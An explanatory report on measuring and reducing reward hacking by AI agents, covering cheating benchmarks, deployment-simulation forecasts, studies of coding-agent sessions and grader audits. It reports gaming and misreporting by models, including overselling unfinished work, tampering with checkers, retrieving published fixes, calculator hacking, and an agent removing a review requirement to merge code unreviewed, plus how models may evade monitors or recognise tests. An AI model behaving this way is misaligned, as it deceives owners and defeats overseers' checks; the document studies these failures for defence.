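An overall rate can hide large differences between tasks. On CheatBench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 percent of certain game tasks and in 100 percent of the knowledge-work scenarios, such as writing reports or answering complex questions, according to Infobae. If CheatBench's ten categories have equal weight, replacing a category with a 5 percent cheating rate with one at 100 percent would raise the overall rate by 9.5 percentage points without any change in the model.

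For a narrow task, the rate in the most similar category is therefore a better guide than the average. For someone choosing a model to write reports, the relevant figure is the 100 percent. Gray Swan's tracker gives results for each model in each environment, so an owner can look up the environment most like their task, but there are so few scenarios that a single environment may contain only 10 or 15 runs.

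An owner whose system does several kinds of work can weight the categories to match. With shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and a published rate r for each kind,

expected rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

If 90 percent of the work resembled the game tasks and 10 percent the knowledge work, Fable 5.1's expected rate would be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100, or 14.5 percent, and more than two thirds of the hacks would come from the knowledge work. This rate is for jobs with a planted answer, so it will be too high for work that rarely offers one.

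### What the instructions rule out

CheatBench leaves the planted answers available and doesn't explicitly forbid the agent to use them. Mantas Mazeika, one of its authors, told IT Brew that guardrails such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the cheating, because developers have made models strongly inclined to follow instructions. If he is right, an owner could lower the 48.2 percent rate by adding a sentence to the prompt.

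It is hard to predict how much of the cheating a stricter prompt would prevent. One such prompt almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the impossible contest problems of Zhong and colleagues, but it had much less effect on their larger software projects. The warnings that Prasad and colleagues added to their data tasks also had much less effect. A published rate should therefore come with the wording of the prompt, and a rate measured without any prohibition is weak evidence of how the model behaves under one.

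Prompts don't work simply by telling the model something it doesn't know. Like o3 in METR's 2025 tests, a Claude Opus model on CheatBench took a shortcut that it could identify as wrong. It had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that it should not look at or copy them, then immediately issued a command to read the file.

An instruction may still help by making the rule more prominent or by giving the model an acceptable way to stop. But imprecise wording can backfire. Mazeika warns that models follow directives "almost to a fault", so a ban on looking up answers online might stop an agent from reading the documentation it needs.

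### Difficult jobs and long ones

The protein case also shows why difficulty matters, since the model tried honest work seven times before it opened the file. If a model hacks only when it is stuck, its hacking rate is

rate = q × w,

where q is the share of jobs on which its honest attempts fail and w is the chance that it then takes a shortcut that is within reach.

On a benchmark of very hard tasks, q is close to 1, so the measured rate is close to w. On everyday work q may be small. Suppose a model takes the shortcut 48 percent of the time when it is stuck. Its rate would be 48 percent on a benchmark where it is always stuck, but about 1 percent on jobs where it is stuck 2 percent of the time. Astra's two figures could therefore come from the same disposition to cheat, even though they are far apart. This is only a possibility, because the figures are for different versions of Astra and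 Gray Swan's scenarios may be just as hard. The formula also leaves out the fact that models sometimes take a shortcut when they could have done the job honestly.

Longer jobs give a model more opportunities. If each step of a job has an independent chance h of containing a hack, the chance that a job with k steps contains at least one is

1 − (1 − h)ᵏ.

If a model has an independent 1 percent chance of hacking at each step, the chance that it hacks at least once is 1 percent for a single step, about 10 percent for 10 steps and about 39 percent for 50. A model tested on 50-step jobs can therefore have a hacking rate about 39 times as high as one tested on single steps, even if both are equally likely to hack at each step.

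Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* lets researchers study this by setting tasks both independently and in chains. Its shortcuts arise fairly naturally in work with tools. An agent can skip a verification step, infer an answer from information stored near the task or tamper with a function that affects the evaluation. If the rate on chains is higher than the formula predicts, that would suggest that the model becomes more inclined to hack as a job goes on, in addition to having more opportunities, while a lower rate would suggest that the hacks are concentrated in a few runs, as in the game series that Roth and colleagues studied.

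AISI's monitor labels both individual actions and whole runs, so hacking can be reported as a rate per action or per run. The rate per run is usually more useful to an owner, because a single hacked step can spoil the result. But that rate applies only to jobs about as long as the runs it was measured on.

### Training, and the program around the model

Two models of similar ability may hack at different rates because their developers trained them differently. Much of the recent progress in reasoning came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards whatever passes the check. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the effect of this training in eight settings, including office jobs with no programming, such as logging sales and entering data. The training raised hacking rates by 32 to 170 percent.

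These increases are relative, so a model that hacked in 10 percent of runs before the training would hack in 13.2 percent after the smallest increase and 27 percent after the largest. At a starting rate of 0.1 percent, even the largest increase would leave the rate below 0.3 percent, which might be acceptable for a tool whose mistakes are easy to fix. The result is therefore a reason to retest a model when its supplier adds reasoning, but not to reject every reasoning model.

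The office jobs make the finding more useful because they suggest that the problem isn't confined to code and tests. A model can learn to satisfy a checker in programming and then face a different one in data entry. Someone running a narrow clerical task therefore can't dismiss the published rates just because most come from programming.

Published rates also depend on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools, shows it the results and determines when a run ends. CheatBench tested some models in their developers' own harnesses. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* lists Astra in OpenAI's Codex, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code. This resembles how customers use the models, but a difference between two rates could then come from either the model or the harness. A harness can have a large effect. Most of GPT-5's cheating on contradictory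 software tasks disappeared once Zhong and colleagues let it ask for human help.

A model's rate on the same benchmark can change. CheatBench's September results included Muse Spark 1.3, and no model scored below 48.2 percent. By October, Muse Spark 1.3's rate was 39 percent, according to IT Brew. A fall of at least nine points suggests that the tasks, the scoring or the harness had changed, so it would be a mistake to compare a new model's October rate with an old model's September rate. The October rates still differ widely between models, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 11 percent and Grok at 78 percent.

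### When a model may know the test

A low rate could mean that the model seldom hacks or that it has learned to behave well on tests of this kind. Developers have more opportunity than outsiders to train on something similar to their own tests, even by accident. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it built after training the model, and how its test with planted temptations relates to that training. In the revised text, OpenAI also warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI advises readers to consider the results together with the failures that remain, the evidence of evaluation awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

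The same document has a section on what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade or reward its work. Such reasoning is not a hack in itself, and the model may still do the task honestly. But it shows that the model is paying attention to the grader, and such a model might hack less when it expects a check than when it doesn't.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, raises a stronger objection, that Astra's good test results probably overstate its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which the post describes as misaligned. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after Sol and plausibly trained both in similar ways. The post argues that a large improvement is doubtful because OpenAI would have had to correct serious reward hacking in that short time, using techniques that were new, had failed on Sol, or had deliberately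 not been used on it.

The argument is indirect, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training changed, and two months may be enough to fix a specific fault. But the September CheatBench rate of 48.2 percent is a good reason not to generalise from the developer's favourable results. Gray Swan's 0.8 percent for the later GPT-6.2 Astra is independent evidence of real improvement. It would be more convincing if the model also did well on unpublished scenarios that looked like ordinary work.

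Gray Swan's independence is also limited, because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It publishes the results by environment, which helps because other researchers can look for odd patterns. Hacking rates shouldn't be treated as a measure of safety in general. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on tests of whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack a model, although OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest hacking rates.

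Monitoring can create a similar problem. Mazeika told IT Brew that reinforcement learning might inadvertently train models to hide what they did, because evading a monitor can be the most efficient way to earn the reward. If that happens, a falling rate could mean that the monitor is missing more hacks. Checks that don't depend on the model's written reasoning, such as held-out tests or logs of the files the model opened, are harder to fool this way.

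### When a hack counts as a success

Hacking can also make a model seem more capable than it is, because benchmarks without checks for hacks count them as successes.

NIST found examples by examining the records of earlier tests. Cybench is a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges in which, as in AISI's tests, a model has to find a flag. Some of the solutions are available online. NIST found three cases where GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one where o3 did. It found none for the other models it examined. These cases are few, but NIST could not have identified them from the scores alone.

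The same can happen in tests of software repair. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, have since been fixed, so an agent that can download a later version of the software can copy the fix. The copied code works, so a held-out test would not catch the copying. But the score no longer indicates whether the agent could repair a bug that nobody has fixed yet, which is what its owner would want it to do.

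METR's 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring of cheating can matter. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

Such a range can arise even if the model cheats on only a minority of tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the success rate, with task length on a logarithmic scale, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Suppose a model is tested only on one-hour and 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly on 90 percent of the one-hour tasks and 40 percent of the 16-hour tasks, and cheats on some of the remaining 16-hour tasks.

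| Share of 16-hour tasks with a cheat | Horizon if cheats count as failures | Horizon if cheats are left out | Horizon if cheats count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 hours | 16 hours | 30 hours |
| 30% | 10 hours | 24 hours | 91 hours |

Counting the cheats as successes raises the success rate on long tasks, which moves the crossing point outwards. It also flattens the curve, so the crossing point moves much further than one might expect from the change in success rate. In the last column, the curve has to extend well beyond the longest task in the test, where there are no results to check it against.

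Counting cheats as failures is best for an owner who wants to know how much usable work a model will do as it stands. It may underestimate what the model could do honestly, since a model that takes a shortcut might have finished the job without it. Leaving cheats out assumes that the model would have succeeded on those tasks as often as on others of the same length, which is optimistic if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting cheats as successes gives the highest figure, but it assumes that the model would have completed every one of those tasks honestly, which is hard to believe if it cheats because the task is too difficult.

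### Whether more capable models hack more

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models hack more often, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Rogero was more confident that capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

In Gray Swan's tests, newer models mostly hacked less. Claude Opus 5 hacked in 14.1 percent of its tests and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance if the runs are independent. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 percent, far below the 62.8 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash. But newer models differ from older ones in more than capability. Their developers may have trained them specifically not to hack, or to recognise tests. xAI's Grok 4.7 is also a recent model, but it hacked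 in 50.9 percent of its tests.

The Decoder reports that AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating. A link would have been hard to detect, because AISI compared only five models, all near the frontier. The differences between developers on Gray Swan's tracker are much larger than those among AISI's models, which suggests that training choices currently matter more than capability.

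More sophisticated hacks complicate these comparisons because the judge may miss more of them, which lowers the measured rate. Suppose two models each hack in 4 percent of runs, and the judge catches 90 percent of the less capable model's hacks but only 60 percent of the more capable model's. Their measured rates will be 3.6 and 2.4 percent, so the more capable model will appear to hack a third less often. This is another reason to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model.

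Capability can also push the rate in both directions at once. A better model gets stuck less often, which lowers q, but it may be better at finding a shortcut when it does get stuck, which raises w. With invented figures, the effects could cancel out:

| | Gets stuck (q) | Hacks when stuck (w) | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Newer model, same jobs | 20% | 20% | 4% |
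| Newer model, harder jobs | 40% | 20% | 8% |

A study that gave both models the same jobs would find no change in the rate. But owners often give a better model harder work, which doubles the rate in this example. An owner whose task stays the same, such as data entry with a fixed set of forms, is more likely to benefit from the upgrade than one who keeps expanding the task.

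## Measuring reward hacking in real use

The hacking rate measured in a test depends on how often the testers make a shortcut available. In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI warned that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts are "not representative of average production traffic". A system's owner needs to know the hacking rate on the work people give it. Before a release, a developer can estimate that rate by rerunning past tasks with the new model. After a release, anyone with access to the records can read them and count the cases of hacking.

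### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI makes such forecasts. The procedure, called deployment simulation, has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
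3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, write grading instructions for each kind, and freeze them.
5. Use the frozen graders to label the replies. The share that they flag is the forecast.
6. After the release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

Freezing the graders matters because changing their instructions could change the measured rate even if the model behaved the same. But freezing them doesn't correct their mistakes. If a grader misses half of all cases both before and after the release, the forecast can match the later measurement while the true rate is twice as high.

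The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about using a tool. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and all work in Codex, so the forecasts provide little evidence about coding agents.

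The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the results; their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. They registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

### How good the forecasts were

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 7.

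Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92 percent) and OpenAI's hard prompts did so 7 times (54 percent). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model had failed on them, so they could not predict a change. The comparison doesn't cover dishonesty, because OpenAI had no hard prompts for it. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the large changes.

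A cheaper forecast is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. On GPT-5.4, the simulation had no overall advantage over this assumption. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but some of its misses were large. These four categories show the range, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
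| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the observed rate is q, a forecast of a does worse than a forecast of b by approximately

q × ln(b/a) + a − b,

and a negative result means that a did better. For lying about tools, the simulation gained about 97 points on this measure (in the table's units) because it foresaw a threefold rise. It lost about 100 points on fabricated facts and 57 on calculator hacking. Its total deficit over all 20 categories was 65, so without calculator hacking the two methods would have been nearly level.

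The simulation had seemed a better guide than the old rate until the researchers found that GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts had been entered as 74 instead of 267.7. The error, which they disclosed and corrected, had made the old rate look much worse than it was.

The simulation was the closer of the two in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. OpenAI reasonably argues that the large changes matter most, but nobody knows before the release which categories those will be.

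### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. For example, it might send the browser a sum before answering a factual question.

OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which implies that something in training rewarded it. Williams and colleagues don't explain the fault in the reward. One plausible explanation is that training gave credit for using the browser, whether or not the model found anything, and a calculation was the easiest way to use it. The GPT-5.4 system card calls the behaviour "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests another explanation, that a real search may have required the model to cite its sources while a calculation did not. In either case, the proxy would be a visible sign of research, and the intended goal would be an answer based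 on research.

When the researchers simulated GPT-5.1's release after the fact, their automated audit found calculator hacking without instructions to look for it. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour that was already known. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the simulation would have contained only about three cases in every 200,000 replies, and the audit could easily have missed them.

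The GPT-5.4 forecast implied that calculator hacking would fall to less than a sixth of its previous rate. Instead, the rate more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and conversations now matched real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulated environment. The environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect that the main problem was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since addressed. This explanation is plausible for a behaviour that depends on a browser,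 but it needs to be tested on another release.

An error this large severely limits what a forecast can justify. Suppose OpenAI had been willing to accept 10 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4 would have passed with its forecast of 1.7, but the real rate would have been three and a half times the limit. To allow for another 21-fold error, OpenAI would have to require a forecast below about 0.5 per 100,000, or 1 in 200,000, which is the lowest rate it expects the method to measure. If errors never exceeded the median of 1.5 times, a forecast below 6.7 per 100,000 would be enough.

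Forecasts that are too high also cause problems. OpenAI points out that a forecast of a large increase is hard to act on if the increase might be an artefact of the simulation.

The forecast is still useful when each case does little harm and the developer can withdraw the model quickly. In the first 100,000 real replies, the frozen graders would have flagged about 35 cases of calculator hacking instead of the expected 2, a difference too large to be chance. If a behaviour could do irreversible damage, 35 cases would already be too many, and the developer would need another reason to believe the system was safe.

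### When a model recognises the test

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or real use. They also measured how often GPT-5.2's reasoning included metagaming (thinking about the grader).

| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
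|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |

The copy mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A model that can identify a test when asked may not have been thinking about this while it worked. The metagaming figures are better evidence, but some of the 76 percent may reflect the hacking itself rather than suspicion of a test, because a model looking for a way to fool a grader has to think about the grader.

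A model that recognises a test might hack less than it would for a customer, or it might hack more because it treats an obviously artificial problem as a puzzle in which any trick is fair. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Counting how often a model mentions that it is being tested is a poor way to measure the problem. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 mentioned this in its reasoning in only 1.2 percent of samples. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for AI developers, found such mentions in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions in its system card against treating the fall as good news, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A model could recognise a test just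 as often but write about it less.

### Replaying the work of agents

Most hacks found on coding tasks involve tool use, which is hard to replay. An agent may read files, run programs and call online services hundreds of times in one job, and those files and services will have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would risk the harm the forecast is meant to prevent.

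OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding jobs by OpenAI employees. The imitator could look up what happened in the original job and how tools had responded in other jobs, run commands on a copy of the code from the date of the job, and read from network services without changing anything. A third model, the detector, then compared a real record with a simulated one and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated record 11.6 percent of the time when the imitator had none of this extra help, and 49.5 percent of the time when the imitator had all of it, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the imitator and the detector, so a new detector might find clues that this one missed.

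Replaying GPT-5.4's jobs with GPT-5.4 was a more direct check, and it produced misbehaviour rates close to those in real use. That is promising for forecasting hacking by a coding agent, but these jobs came from a single company.

Outsiders can run a rougher version with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data.

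The owner of a narrow system may be in a better position than either group. A company that uses an agent only to repair code has records of that work, and next month's jobs will probably resemble last month's. Before switching to a new model, it can have the model redo a sample of past jobs on copies of the code, then run held-out tests on the results. This avoids the weakness of a forecast based on chats, where a judge has to decide from the text alone whether the work was good.

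### Reading coding sessions after the fact

In August 2026, a group of researchers examined 8,600 existing records of coding-agent sessions. Some were the group's own, and the others came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers.

The idea came from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post describing agents that oversell their work. Its author acknowledges that he sees more of these faults because he often gives agents very difficult tasks and leaves them to run for a long time, which makes the faults both more common and more visible. Counting them across many people's sessions can show how common they are in more ordinary use.

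The researchers counted two behaviours. Overselling means describing the work to the user more favourably than the evidence supports, when the agent could easily have given an accurate report. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission, such as by switching off tests or skipping a required review. They classed a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going into live use.

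They built the judge in stages. Claude Fable expanded their short description of each behaviour into detailed instructions, which they reviewed and rewrote where necessary. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases the judge rated severe, compared its labels with a small set of their own, and revised the instructions. Claude Opus 5 then judged all the sessions. For every case it rated severe, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the best argument it could that nothing wrong had happened, and then decided whether to overturn the rating.

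Of the public sessions, 1.8 percent contained severe overselling and 1.9 percent contained severe monitor evasion. Some sessions may have had both, so between 1.9 and 3.7 percent had at least one.

In one session, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each and saved them as the user's own. In another, an agent's code needed a reviewer's approval before it could be merged into the main version of the project. The agent removed that requirement, merged the code, and then restored the requirement.

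The checks on the judge were designed mainly to remove false alarms, so the rates could be too low. The researchers found it especially hard to detect when an agent fails to mention something, because the judge has to search the whole record for a missing step. They did not publish an estimate of how many cases the judge missed, and an owner would need that estimate to correct the rate.

One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had unusually detailed review rules, which gave the agent more opportunities to evade review. If that user ran only a small share of the sessions, the rate for everyone else was about 1 percent.

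For the same reason, the rates can't be used to rank models, because people choose different models for different work. Suppose two models each evade review in 4 percent of the sessions that have review rules. If 75 percent of one model's sessions have such rules and 25 percent of the other's do, their overall rates will be 3 percent and 1 percent, even though they behave identically. A fair comparison would give both models the same jobs, as a replay does.

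### Counting the times developers object

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) detected agents' failures by searching 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects for places where a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. About 5,800 of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, so the results are not fully independent of the August study.

GPT-5.4 read each session and flagged possible episodes in which the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. A second pass discarded the 46 percent that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

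The most common complaint, in 38.3 percent of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. In 22.6 percent, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by saying that a feature worked when the developer replied that it didn't. Developers complained about faulty code in 17.8 percent. An episode could have more than one label.

In 90.5 percent of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleted unsaved work. But Tang and colleagues warn against concluding that the agents are safe, because the developers were watching. When a session showed how a problem ended, the agent had corrected itself unprompted only 3 percent of the time.

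This method misses any problem that the developer never mentions. Some developers quietly fix a small mistake or undo the agent's change, which leaves no trace in the conversation. The limitation is worse for reward hacking, because a developer who is fooled by a hack has no reason to complain. Complaints therefore mostly reveal the hacks that developers notice. An agent that got better at disguising its hacks would generate fewer complaints.

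Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. Misreporting could therefore have become less common per message even as its share grew. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages and the share that involved misreporting rose from 20 to 25 percent, misreporting would have fallen from 2 to 1.25 per 100 messages.

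### Messages, sessions and complaints

Each of these studies has a figure for agents that misrepresent their work, and the figures look wildly different.

| Study | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.4 replies that claim unfinished work is complete | 0.26% of replies |
| August 2026 study | Public coding sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions |
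| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which the agent misreported its work | 22.6% of episodes with an objection |

Much of the difference comes from the denominators. *SWE-chat* contains about 6,000 sessions, 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool uses, or roughly 10 prompts and 59 tool uses per session. If 0.26 percent of replies misrepresented the work, and each reply were independent, about 2.6 percent of 10-reply sessions would contain at least one such reply, which is close to the 1.8 percent for coding sessions. The figures are close partly by luck, since the first comes from chat and includes minor cases, while the second comes from coding and counts only severe ones. But the calculation shows that the first two rows don't conflict.

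The denominator in the last row contains only occasions when something had already gone wrong, so the figure is not a rate of misbehaviour. Multiplying 22.6 percent by 16,118 episodes and dividing by 20,574 sessions gives about 18 episodes of misreporting per 100 sessions. This is ten times the rate of severe overselling, but the difference is plausible because the count includes every premature "done" that a developer noticed. Some sessions had several such episodes, so fewer than 18 percent of sessions were affected.

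Even rates with the same denominator can mislead when some messages set off more work than others. Tang and colleagues found 13.2 episodes per 100 user messages when the agent worked in a code editor and 5.1 when it worked from the command line. People tend to give command-line agents larger jobs with fewer messages, so the lower rate doesn't show that those agents make fewer mistakes for the same amount of work. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-chat* benchmark also counts by prompt, using a judge model to decide whether the developer accepted the work or pushed back in the next message. It comes with a warning that its data are field observations, not a controlled comparison.

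An owner should usually measure reward hacking by the unit in which the harm occurs. This is the finished job for a coding agent and the single reply for an assistant that answers unrelated questions.

### How much of this is reward hacking

None of these studies was designed to measure reward hacking alone. Calculator hacking is the category closest to pure reward hacking, and it occurred in 0.035 percent of GPT-5.4's replies. Most of the other categories combine hacks with other faults.

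| What the studies counted | When it is reward hacking | When it is something else |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling and misreported work | The agent makes failed work look successful to whoever will judge it | The agent misread a result and believed its own report |
| Monitor evasion | The agent makes a check pass without doing what the check is for | The work is sound, and the agent skips a slow step to save time |
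| Broken instructions | The forbidden action raises the score | The agent forgot the instruction or lost track of it |
| Faulty code | The agent wrote it to satisfy the tests and nothing more | The agent made an ordinary mistake |
| Harmful content | Rarely, unless training rewarded pleasing the user at any cost | The model failed to refuse a request |

One case in the August study clearly belongs in the middle column. An agent got errors from a program that checks code for mismatched data types. It considered fixing them, then wrote a loop that added a line to the top of each test file telling the checker to skip it. The errors were still in the code but no longer appeared in the report. In many other cases of monitor evasion, the agent reasoned that a change was too small to need the full review. That is disobedient and could be dangerous, but the agent was avoiding the process more than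 it was gaming a score.

So the 1.8 and 1.9 percent figures don't set an upper or lower limit on the rate of reward hacking in coding sessions. They include conduct that isn't hacking, and they leave out mild hacks and any that the record doesn't reveal, such as a function that treats the tested inputs specially and comes with a confident explanation. The figures are still a concern for the company that could accept severe hacks in 0.2 percent of its sessions, because it would already be at its limit if only one in nine of the severe cases were a hack.

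The company could get a more useful number from its own records by having a reader review each session that the judge flags. A session counts towards the hacking rate only if the agent's action improved a score or satisfied a check, and the work also failed its purpose. Because the work is narrow, the company can often check whether it failed by running a held-out test on the session's code. It can do the same for a random sample of sessions that the judge passed.

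## Reducing reward hacking in training and at the point of use

If a coding agent hacks too often, a company's options depend on how much of the system it controls. A developer who trains the model can change the grader, the reward and the length of training. A company that rents the finished model can change only its own tests, the agent's permissions and the instructions. Both should start by fixing faults in the grader, so that the agent can no longer exploit them.

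### Attacking the grader before the agent does

Developers usually check that a grader accepts a correct solution and rejects a wrong one. An audit also measures how high a score an attacker can get without doing the task.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated such audits with BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent through three stages. The agent first maps how a benchmark runs and scores an attempt, noting every point where the scorer handles something the tested model can influence. It then searches those points for eight known kinds of flaw, such as an answer stored where the model can access it. Finally, it builds a working exploit that uses only what a tested model could see and do. This makes the findings easy to confirm by checking whether the exploit raises the score.

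BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of the benchmarks, its exploits got nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how much of a benchmark an agent could hack.

A second agent then patched the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, and only four patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. Wang and colleagues then alternated further attacks and patches on four of the better-designed benchmarks. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100 percent to below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on two within three rounds.

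The other benchmarks had faults that no patch could fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process, so their owners would have to rebuild them. The benchmarks that stayed secure kept the agent strictly separate from the scorer and scored it by fixed rules. Both are much easier to build in at the start than to add later.

These percentages measure the opportunity to hack. An ordinary agent may ignore a flaw that BenchJack can exploit. It may also find one that BenchJack missed, so a hackable share of zero doesn't guarantee a hacking rate of zero. The audit is still worthwhile for a narrow task, where the owner may have only one grader to attack. Owners who don't want to run an automated attack can use the 30-question checklist that Wang and colleagues published with BenchJack.

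### Blocking shortcuts during training

Some shortcuts appear only as an agent improves. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a coding model on real GitHub bugs, whose fixes were already public. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) reports that the team removed the parts of each project's stored history that could reveal the fix, but later in training the agent learned to download the history again.

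Disconnecting the agent from the network would have prevented this, but the agent needed the network to install packages and read documentation. The team instead blocked any command that contained both a link to the project's repository and a word associated with network access, and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

The team published training curves with and without the blocker. Without the blocker, the agent found more ways to retrieve the published fixes as it became more capable. With it, the agent learned to work longer on each job, and the average number of turns rose from 50 to 130. Either kind of learning could have raised the pass rate, so the team had to read the runs to tell which was happening. It concluded from them that the blocker had "effectively eliminated" hacking, but gave no hacking rate.

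A rule about the words in a command is a list of forbidden actions, so it is open to Yudkowsky's objection that the next-best plan may be a similar one that the list omits. The team's later work, *The Verification Horizon*, supports this objection. The team had removed future fixes from the project histories and disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it, but another Qwen model still retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3 percent of training runs. Of those runs, 72.3 percent passed, compared with 60.0 percent of all runs, so the reward still favoured retrieval. When the model tampered with the tests, only 47.3 percent of runs passed, which suggests that the hardening had removed most of the advantage of that shortcut.

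### Goblins and long web pages

Learned graders have a different weakness, because their faults are preferences that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*, use of "goblin" rose 175 percent and "gremlin" 52 percent.

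The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often because of a reward used to train its "Nerdy" personality, an optional style of reply. The reward was supposed to identify good answers but also favoured creature metaphors. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per reply as in the other styles. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit beyond the Nerdy personality.

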